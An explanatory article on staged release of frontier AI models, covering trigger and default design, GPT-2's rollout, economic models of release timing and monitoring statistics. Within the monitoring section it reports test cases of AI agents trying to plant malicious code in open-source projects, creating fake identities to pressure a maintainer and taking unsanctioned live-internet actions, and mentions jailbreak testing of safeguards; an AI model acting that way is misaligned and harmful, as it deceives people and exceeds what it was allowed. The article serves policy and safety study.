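# Staged release of frontier AI capabilities under rules and defaults set in advance

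## What is a staged release with rules and defaults set in advance?

A staged release makes an AI model, or one capability of a model, available in steps, each wider than the last, with a decision between steps. Developers consider it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, when misuse could do serious damage and laboratory tests cannot determine how much. They could instead release the model to everyone at once or keep it in-house.

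In a staged release with rules and defaults set in advance, a company writes down beforehand what it will watch, which readings will stop or advance the release, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides in time. A company can also run a staged release on judgement alone. Rules set in advance became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a restricted group first and US Executive Order 14409 addressed models with advanced cyber capabilities.

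### The five parts, in an invented policy

A *stage* is a period with fixed rules on who may use the model, for what purposes and with which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, automated filters, account checks and monitoring. The developer uses *monitoring* during the stage to learn how people use the model and how well the safeguards work. A *trigger* is a measurement or event, named in advance, that requires a stated response. A person or body holds the *decision right*, the recognised power to advance, stop or reverse the release. The *default* is the outcome that takes effect if the holder does not act by the deadline.

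Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The policy below is invented and shorter than a real one would be, but it has all five parts.

| | Vetted stage | Customer stage | Public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | 50 vetted organisations | Paying customers with a checked identity | Anyone with an account |
| Length | 30 days | 60 days | Open-ended |
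| Hacking functions | Finding flaws and writing working attacks, on the organisation's own systems only | Finding and repairing flaws in the customer's own code | Explaining and repairing flaws |
| Monitoring | Staff review the usage logs every day | Outside testers attack the filters every week | Outside testers attack the filters every week |
| Trigger | One confirmed attack on an outsider: all access stops within a day | Testers beat the filters in more than 2 of 100 attempts: back to the vetted stage | The same failure rate: back to the customer stage |
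| Decision right | A safety committee of five, by majority | The same committee | The same committee |
| Default at the deadline | The model stays with the 50 | The model stays with customers | No deadline |

Triggers set what the company must do if a specified event occurs, while defaults set what happens if the committee has not decided by the deadline. If one of the 50 organisations breaks into somebody else's network on day 12, the company must cut off access without a committee vote. This is a *rollback*, in which the company withdraws access or restores restrictions after a stage has begun. Suppose instead that the 30 days pass without incident, but the committee is still waiting for a tester's report on the last day. Under the policy as written, the 50 organisations keep the model and the paying customers wait, which is a *default hold*. If the company had changed that one line in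 the table to a *default release*, which administrative lawyers call deemed approval, the same committee with the same evidence could see sales open the next morning, although nobody had read the report.

The developer does not have to make every release decision itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose which outsiders get early access. Auditors whom the developer picks may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. With a board, the developer would no longer make that choice.

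### GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known staged release, that of OpenAI's GPT-2, involved a good deal of monitoring but had no written triggers or stated default. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with passable prose, on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Running the model requires a file of these numbers, usually called its weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full weights, the dataset or the training code. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for instance in misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

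OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure of the decision. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a discussion of publication norms. The only next step it promised was to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

The phrase "staged release" first appeared in May, after the smallest model was already out. OpenAI then published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. It listed the factors it had considered: how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how much human effort that took, how soon others would replicate the work, signs of real-world use, demonstrations of possible misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and the views of experts. OpenAI did not put numbers on these factors or rank them by importance.

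In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Four research institutions were by then studying the models: Cornell looked at whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute at misuse by extremists, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin at detection. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Automated detectors had accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. In the same post that released the larger model, OpenAI wrote that the evidence on persuasion made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. It had no threshold on record, so an outsider could not tell what the caution had changed.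 OpenAI said it would release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million version altered the plan. This condition was close to a trigger, but OpenAI did not specify what kind of finding, or how much misuse, would count.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Readers surveyed by Cornell had rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Researchers at Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Others had also published larger language models since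 August, so withholding the full model would probably have done little to limit access to such models. OpenAI went ahead with its plan partly to give later developers a complete test case of staged release.

OpenAI had set no rule in advance for how the credibility scores would affect release. It cited the small rise at the last step, 0.19 points, as a reason to be more inclined to release the full model. The rise at the step before had been 0.65 points, more than three times as large, and OpenAI had released that model too. If the company had written in February that it would hold back any size scoring more than half a point above its predecessor, the 774-million-parameter model would have failed and the full model would have passed, assuming the survey results were ready in time. Half a point may well be a poor threshold, but people outside the company could have argued with it before the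 release and checked afterwards whether OpenAI had followed it.

### Degrees of access, and which steps a developer can undo

Each stage of GPT-2's release made a larger version available for anyone to download. Later releases have more often kept one model and widened access to it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders the levels of access from fully closed to fully open. In a fully closed release, only the developer's staff can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. The next level is hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's servers and people type into a web page, as with ChatGPT. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies build the model into their own software while it still runs on the developer's servers. With downloadable access, users hold the weights themselves, and the model is called open-weight. A fully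 open release also makes the training data and all other components public.

At several of these points, the developer can also choose to admit everyone or only people it has approved. *Trusted access* means giving only approved people, usually security defenders or researchers, access to a restricted capability. It seems more useful to treat staged release as movement along the line than as a sixth level between closed and hosted, which is where Solaiman's framework puts it. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was a hosted service for seven months before the company offered it through an API.

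Release options divide at the point where the weights leave the developer's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares access to a model that stays on those servers to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The user can use the model without getting the information needed to copy or alter it, and the developer can monitor use, block an account, change the rules or withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and can pass it on. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists this loss of control as a risk in its own right, because nobody can decommission a model once its weights are public.

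By that measure, all four of GPT-2's steps were irreversible. OpenAI could hold back the next size but could not recall the ones already released, so the only useful trigger would have been one that stopped further stages. Shevlane therefore classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure, not structured access. The small models were worse at most tasks, including harmless ones, and OpenAI could not control how people used them once downloaded.

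A model's weights may also become public before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. A policy of releasing weights last therefore depends on how well the developer protects them during all the earlier stages. That order is still sensible. Gipiškis and colleagues describe giving access through an API first, to look for dangerous features, and releasing the weights afterwards if the developer is confident that the systemic risk is minimal.

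Even a hosted stage is only partly reversible. In the invented policy, the company can close 50 accounts within a day, but it cannot take back an attack program that an organisation has already written. Users can also train an imitation on a model's outputs, which is one reason Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries. People also come to depend on access, and Kembery and Reed (2024) point out in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that withdrawing it can harm the groups that were using it. A technically trivial rollback may therefore still be hard to carry out.

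### What a developer can stage

"Wider" can refer to the people who get access, the capabilities the developer switches on, or the safeguards it applies, and these can change separately. When the invented policy moves from the vetted stage to the customer stage, more people get access, but the company switches off the model's ability to write attacks and adds filters. OpenAI instead released GPT-2 with no restriction on users, in increasingly large and capable versions.

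Developers can divide access to a hosted model much more finely than OpenAI divided the release of GPT-2. According to Shevlane, Google's image-analysis service could recognise the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use that feature. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Kembery and Reed propose that developers set out access in a grid, with groups of users down one side (governments, trusted auditors, researchers, the public) and kinds of access along the other (chat, API, fine-tuning, which means further training on the user's own data, and downloadable weights). Each cell would record how strong the evidence is that this kind of access is safe for this group. They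 also say companies should commit in advance to the conditions for expanding or reducing access.

### Why fix the rules before the model is ready

Most of the case for commitment in advance rests on timing. When a strong model is finished, its developer has spent the money, customers are asking for it, and a rival may be a few weeks behind. A committee that sets its standard of evidence at that point will know how each option would affect the company, while people who set the standard six months earlier won't know yet. Kembery and Reed make a related argument about incentives: a company may favor a form of access because it brings in more paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users. They give no data on actual release decisions. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a company will keep an inconvenient rule just because the rule was set earlier. Several developers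 have published safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous-capability thresholds to required safeguards and release decisions. Their record of following these frameworks is a better test of whether advance commitments hold.

Rules need to be precise as well as set in advance. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists the practice of tying risk thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The developer can then decide its response beforehand and act at once. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept its commitment, which they could not do if it had only said "we will proceed with caution."

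The drawback is that whoever writes the rule knows less than they will later. The same document acknowledges that the science of testing AI models is too young for any fixed list of tests to catch every risk reliably. It suggests conservative thresholds, periodic revision, and room for surprising observations that no listed test covers. So a good policy also has to specify in advance how it will be revised.

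Regulators in other fields have met this problem, and one answer is planned adaptation. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, reserve the term for programmes that commit in advance to re-examining an existing policy from scratch and systematically gather new facts for that re-examination. Research that is not used to revise rules does not qualify. The US highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to change one. The paper screened 32 American initiatives for revising rules and found five that qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. In all five, the people who assess the evidence are somewhat separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. A fixed review also gives researchers and their funders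 a reason to produce evidence, since they know that somebody will need it. Reviews can still run late. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its air quality standards every five years, but the agency fell behind and began several of the reviews only after lawsuits had led to court orders.

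## When is releasing in stages better than releasing at once or not at all?

Releasing in stages makes most users wait for a model that may be perfectly safe. The wait is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from the first stage and can still act on it. Economists studied this trade-off in decisions about land long before AI.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness area that somebody wants to develop before anyone knows how much people will value it intact. An owner who preserves it this year can still develop it next year, and may know more by then, but development cannot be undone. Preservation therefore has value beyond what the wilderness is worth this year, even for an owner who does not mind risk. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the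 information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. An AI developer that holds back a model for six months gains none of this value if it studies nothing in that time.

A first stage is closer to what *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) calls a pilot than to waiting, because some people do get the model. The paper compares three choices for a firm considering AI: deploy now, wait, or pay a limited sum for a pilot and decide later. The pilot's value comes only from how it changes the later decision. The paper also repeats a caution from management research that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. To have an option, the firm needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on its losses in the meantime, and a real decision at the end.

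### A worked example

Suppose that releasing an AI model to everyone is worth +100 if the model is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, that keeping it in-house is worth 0, and that the chance of danger is 8%. These numbers are invented and the units don't matter. The expected value of immediate release is 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = +12, which is slightly better than keeping the model in-house. If the chance of danger were above about 9%, keeping it in-house would be better.

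Now suppose the company starts with 5% of users, who account for 5% of the benefit or harm. This stage triggers an alarm 70% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. The company stops the release after any alarm and otherwise opens the model to everyone. The delay reduces the net benefit by 3.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no alarm, full release | 82.8% | +100 | +82.8 |
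| Safe, false alarm, release stops | 9.2% | +5 | +0.5 |
| Dangerous, alarm, release stops | 5.6% | −50 | −2.8 |
| Dangerous, no alarm, full release | 2.4% | −1,000 | −24.0 |
| Cost of delay | 100% | −3 | −3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **+53.5** |

The staged release is worth about 41 more than the immediate one. It reduces expected harm from 80 to about 27, but the company loses about 9 to false alarms and 3 to delay.

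*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how two measures of the value of waiting relate. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already held back. The option value used in investment theory is the net value of holding back in the first place. Applied roughly to the example, the quasi-option value is the gain of about 44 that a company already committed to the stage gets from being able to respond to alarms. Subtracting the 3 for delay leaves the net value of 41.

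Suppose next that the stage provides no information, because dangerous and safe models both set off the alarm 10% of the time. The value falls to about +8, below the +12 for immediate release, and the company shelves a tenth of its safe models for no reason. If it ignored the alarms it would get +9, which is still below +12 because the stage lowers the value without changing the release decision. With false alarms at 10%, the detection rate has to exceed about 15% for the stage to be worth having.

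If detection stays at 70% but somebody steals the weights during the first stage, all the harm of a dangerous model follows even if the company stops. The value of releasing in stages then falls from 53 to about 0, because the company still faces the delay and the false alarms but gets no protection in return. If the chance of such a theft is one in ten, the value falls only to 48.

With everything else as in the table, staging is the best of the three choices when the chance of danger is between about 2% and 21%. Below that range, immediate release is better because there is too little harm to prevent. Above it, the company should not release the model even in stages, because too many dangerous models get through the first stage without an alarm. Without staging, the company would have to keep models with a 9% to 21% chance of danger in-house.

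Staging can thus let a company release more if a few conditions hold. The readings have to differ between safe and dangerous models, and the company has to act on them. Stopping has to prevent most of the harm, which is why control over the weights matters so much. The loss from delay has to be small compared with the harm it may prevent, although in this example it could reach 44 before immediate release became the better choice. The false alarm rate could reach 57% before staging lost its advantage, because the loss from missing a dangerous model is ten times the loss from shelving a safe one. If the company could investigate alarms and clear every false one, with a further loss of 3 from the added delay, the total would rise to about +62.

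The example leaves out a lot. Real models are not simply safe or dangerous, nobody knows the 8% in practice, and the company may not bear the loss of 1,000 itself. Economists have more general theories that address some of these points.

### Does learning call for slower or faster adoption?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-improving one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The harm grows with the technology's capability. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident society becomes that none will.

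A sector should adopt AI once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it after a disaster. That loss is the current chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by what it would then lose. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should adopt AI before the more dangerous ones. Adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

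In their model, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly if its potential damages are larger than its output. Its greater capability makes a disaster worse, and a short delay matters less when the future gains are so large. If the potential damages are small, faster improvement favours faster adoption. In an illustration with a 20% initial chance of disaster, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

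Those decades should not be applied to the release of a single AI model, because they depend on how quickly time without a disaster lowers the estimated risk. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. At that rate, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the estimated chance that one is coming from 20% to about 8%, but a 30-day stage without one would reduce it only to 19.9%. A short stage therefore needs more informative evidence than the absence of a catastrophe.

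In this theory, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that vary by sector could correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman show that where such taxes are impractical, a "regulatory sandbox" is better than leaving firms alone. Low-damage sectors choose freely, while high-damage sectors cannot use the technology until a set date. This resembles a staged release by type of use, with the dangerous uses last.

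The crucial assumption is that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm by using AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. He compares this with what he calls lab learning, where evidence arrives regardless of use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period, compared with having no chance to learn. Optimists are those who would adopt AI on present evidence, and pessimists are those who would not.

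| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real-world use | Faster | Optimist slower; pessimist may start sooner |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist slower; pessimist unchanged |

In the top left cell, full adoption is worth trying at any chance of danger below 16%, compared with a limit of about 9% if there were nothing to learn. This follows from applying Gans's reasoning to the payoffs in the worked example, counting them afresh in each period and valuing the second period at 90% of the first. At a 16% chance of danger, full adoption brings an expected loss of 76 in the first period. It also reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous, so people can then abandon it or carry on, and the expected gain of about 76 in the second period offsets the loss.

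Gans's argument is a serious challenge to staging, but it depends heavily on reversibility. In his reversible case, abandoning AI ends the harm, whereas even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Published weights belong in the right-hand column, where an optimistic developer should slow down. For a pessimistic developer, learning through use supports starting small rather than refusing to release, much as staging did for models with a 9% to 21% chance of danger.

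*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. A firm can learn by scaling up a technology, which is risky because it cannot scale back down, or by letting time pass, which postpones the gains. A regulator wants to influence the firm but doesn't know how much the firm has learned. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain disproportionately if things go well.

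They prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the regulator the best worst-case result. This is a cap on how far the technology may have scaled by each date, and it moves as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given the information it has. The firm may go slower, and if private bad news makes it do so, society benefits too. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they arrived at a simpler tool, a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experimentation.

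The later paper also shows that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later date. The regulator therefore needs no special power to bind itself. This is encouraging for rules set in advance, such as "no more than this many users until we have seen that evidence". But the proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, and a developer that sets its own cap may well want to abandon it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce it.

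### Approval, withdrawal and liability

In a staged release, the developer or regulator decides when to open a stage and when to close it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study these decisions together, with drugs and aircraft among their examples. In their model, a firm pays for tests before launch. Learning continues after launch, perhaps at a different speed, and someone can withdraw the product at any time. All the evidence updates one number, the probability that the product is good for society.

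The ideal policy has three thresholds for that probability. Before launch, the firm gives up if the probability falls to the lowest threshold and launches if it reaches the highest. After launch, the firm withdraws the product if the probability falls to the middle one. A product may therefore stay on the market on evidence that would have been too weak to launch it. A staged release could reasonably work the same way, with a higher standard for opening a stage than for continuing it. In this theory, withdrawal ends the harm, but withdrawing downloadable weights would end very little of it. Preventing harm would then depend almost entirely on the test before release.

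In Henry and colleagues' model, a firm facing no regulation or liability launches at once and never withdraws, because it earns the same amount whether or not the product is harmful, and other people suffer the damage. The paper compares three remedies: approval by a regulator, withdrawal ordered by a regulator, and liability, which makes the firm pay while a bad product is on the market. If testing is cheap, a firm tests longer before launch under the threat of forced withdrawal than under liability, because it wants to delay the possible loss of its market. This holds even where both remedies would take the product off the market at the same point.

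The best combination of approval, withdrawal and liability rules depends on what share of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If that share is small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage the firm from pursuing doubtful products. If it is large, the regulator should drop liability and relax both standards, or the firm will give up on products that society needs. Henry and colleagues give the example of Covid-19 vaccines, for which governments sped up approval and granted companies indemnity.

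They assume test results are public. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) also examines how hard a developer chooses to look for harm. In the paper's model, a firm has a fixed budget, so money spent investigating harm reduces its chance of producing a working product. The regulator can investigate only after launch. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers harm gains nothing and exposes itself to fines. If the regulator can ban such products, the firm has a reason to investigate, as long as the fines for known harm leave it some profit.

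The worked example treated the 70% detection rate as fixed, but the developer influences it through the testers it hires and the logs it reads. A rule that lets the release go ahead unless somebody proves harm rewards the developer for not looking, whereas requiring evidence of safety first gives it a reason to collect that evidence. Figueroa and colleagues mainly consider products that are hard to modify after launch, such as asbestos, so their results fit released weights better than hosted models, whose filters a developer can repair.

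### Is a first stage superfluous if testing is good?

A restricted first stage would probably add little if a developer reliably detects dangerous capabilities in testing, leaves a margin for error, builds filters that withstand attack and watches for misuse after release. Many new models also go only slightly beyond what is already available, so developers would learn little from introducing them gradually.

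The worked example partly supports this argument. If good testing cuts the chance of danger from 8% to 1%, immediate release is worth +89 and staged release +83. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or other factors prevent misuse.

But the developer has to know that its testing is that good. Suppose it is 75% confident that the chance of danger is now 1%, but sees a 25% chance that the tests were uninformative and the chance of danger is still 8%. The average is 2.75%, and staging is again better, by about 76 to 70, so 75% confidence in the tests is not enough to justify skipping the stage. Few developers could honestly claim much more confidence than that, given that the UK government considered the science of testing immature in 2023. A first stage is also one of the few ways to find out whether filters hold up against people the developer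 did not hire.

Staging every minor update would be wasteful, so staged release should probably be reserved for models that add substantially to a dangerous capability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group first, which suggests that it thinks such models now exist.

### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms may not show up among 5% of users. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once many people use it. He argues that laboratory tests can find only the direct effects of AI, not those that emerge as people adapt to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a side effect may become visible only after many people have used the AI for long enough. In that case, a short trial with many users could miss it, and so could a long trial with few.

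If the chance of detecting a dangerous model were proportional to the number of users, as in Gans's theory, a stage with 5% of users would detect one 5% of the time. Even with no false alarms, the staged release in the worked example would then be worth only about +13, hardly better than releasing at once.

For many kinds of misuse, detection need not be proportional to the number of users. A developer can fill the first stage with security specialists who are looking for flaws, and can read the logs more closely than it could for the public. One specialist may find a way around a filter that a million ordinary users would have taken months to find. A small group will still miss rare events, because they are unlikely to occur in so few uses.

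The developer can also enlarge the stage, but going from 5% to 20% of users exposes more people if the model is dangerous. In the worked example, the larger stage is worthwhile only if it raises detection from 70% to at least 81%. Using several stages of increasing size partly solves this problem, because the larger groups receive only models that have already passed the smaller stages.

Limited early stages don't help with a harm that appears only when nearly everyone has the model, such as students losing the motivation to learn. For such harms, the developer has to treat the full release as another stage, with monitoring and a practical way to cut back access. If the weights are public by then, the developer no longer has a practical way to cut back access.

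## What should be monitored, and which readings should stop or advance a release?

The worked example assumed that a dangerous model sets off an alarm 70% of the time. The actual rate at a real stage depends on what the developer measures and how it writes its triggers. The table lists five kinds of evidence a stage can yield, with rough speeds.

| Evidence | How soon it arrives | After the weights are public |
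|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Days to weeks; testing can begin before release | Anyone can run them, but a bad result cannot recall the model |
| Attempts to defeat safeguards | Days to weeks, then continuously | Of little use, because users can remove the safeguards |
| Logged misuse | Minutes for automatic flags, months for what they miss | Lost, except for use on the developer's own servers |
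| Incident reports | Days to months | Still arrive, but are hard to trace to one model |
| Signs that defenders are coping | Weeks to months | Still available |

Capability tests need no users, so a developer can have results before the first stage opens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives frontier and open-weight models the same hacking exercises on simulated networks. These exercises are cheap to run. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one long run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

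Safeguards can get better or worse while the model stays the same, so testers have to keep attacking them. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that they still found one in every system they tested.

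OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a different measure, the share of requests a model refuses in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. At Astra's refusal rate, if 20 attempts were independent, there would be an 83% chance of at least one getting past the model's refusals. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which should catch some persistent attackers. A trigger should probably depend on how much effort a determined tester needs to succeed, as well as on the refusal rate.

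Logs record what users do. Software can flag a suspicious request within minutes, but an attack it does not recognise may go unnoticed until somebody reads the logs. Participants in a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI after deployment and reported repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

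Incident reports from victims, researchers and bystanders can reveal harm that the logs do not. During an AISI test in July 2026, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI found that the agent created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and the maintainer refused. Incident reports continue after the weights are public, although victims will seldom know which model an attacker used.

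Signs that defenders are coping include how quickly they patch reported flaws, how many known flaws remain open, and how often they notice simulated intrusions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days. A release rule could use a related reading, such as the share of serious flaws found in the vetted stage that maintainers have since fixed. This matters most to a developer that plans to publish weights.

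### How to write a trigger

A usable trigger specifies a quantity, a threshold, a sample, a deadline and a required response. The right-hand column below gives these details for the customer-stage rule in the invented policy.

| Part | Too vague to apply | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Robustness of the filters | Share of outside testers' attacks that obtain a working attack program |
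| Threshold | An unacceptable rate | More than 2 in 100 |
| Sample | Regular testing | 100 attacks a week, by at least ten methods, on the version customers use |
| Deadline | Promptly | Testers report within two days; the company acts one day later |
| Required response | Review the safeguards | Customers lose access and the model returns to the vetted stage |

Leaving out any part of the rule gives the company a way to avoid the response. If the rule does not fix the sample, the company can run fewer tests, or easier ones. If it does not fix a deadline, a late report never triggers anything. The rule also has to cover missing data, for instance by blocking any advance until the testers have completed their 100 attacks. If the rule uses a classified test, such as the US government's cyber benchmark, outsiders cannot check whether the company followed the rule.

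Some responses should be automatic. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A company could let software immediately suspend an account or switch off a hacking function, then have staff decide within a day whether to restore it.

Advancing a release needs its own rule, because a week without an alarm may only mean that nobody tested the model much. The company should have to collect a minimum amount of favourable evidence before it opens the next stage. If the readings neither require a rollback nor justify an advance, the model stays at its current stage.

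### What a small stage can rule out

Suppose 10,000 people use a model and none of them causes an incident. If each user independently has a chance *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The result therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but a rate of 3 in 10,000 remains possible and would mean about 30,000 incidents among 100 million users.

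If *n* users have produced no incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 50 organisations in the invented policy, the limit is about 6%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million users without an incident.

Even these limits are optimistic. If monitoring detects only half of all incidents, the upper limit for 10,000 users doubles to 6 in 10,000. Ten thousand employees of a few companies are also not independent users, and people who passed vetting are presumably less likely than the public to attack anyone. A vetted stage with no detected incidents is therefore weak evidence about how the public will use the model.

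The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too, as the figures from Acemoglu and Lensman's model showed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. That counts against the most alarming predictions but is weak evidence about the risk of rarer disasters.

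When incidents occur, the company has to count the runs that contain them rather than the individual actions, because actions within one run are not independent. AISI ran the test that led to the malicious code 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. The better estimate of the incident rate is therefore 10 in 122, or 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. This pooled rate does not describe any particular model, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

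Simulation can supply much larger samples. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. It shows that Astra behaved better on those tasks, but not that it would behave better with hostile users.

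### The 32-step network attack

AISI's test "The Last Ones" shows how uncertain a well-known result can be. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 runs.

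A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 26% to 88%. The wide overlap does not prove that the two rates are equal, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If both checkpoints had the same true rate and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the newer checkpoint would have at least three more successes than the older one about 18% of the time.

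The newer checkpoint was probably better, because it also solved a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. The counts on The Last Ones could not have shown this alone, because with ten runs, one success changes the rate by ten percentage points. GPT-5.5's score also changed, from 2 of 10 in AISI's first count, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), to 3 of 10 in AISI's later post.

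If a company had set a trigger at a 50% success rate on this test, Claude Mythos Preview would have stayed below it in April and crossed it in May. But in 10 attempts, a model whose true success rate is 60% would succeed 4 times or fewer, and so not set off the trigger, about 17% of the time. A model whose true rate is 30% would set it off about 15% of the time.

The company could reduce these errors by running the test more times. A hundred runs would narrow the interval to about ten percentage points either side and, at $85 each, would cost $8,500, which is very little compared with the harm from a wrong release decision. The company could also require the upper end of the interval to be below 50% before the model advances. The model could then advance only if it finished the attack at most once in ten runs, or at most 39 times in 100. The stricter limit for small samples would give the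 developer a reason to test more.

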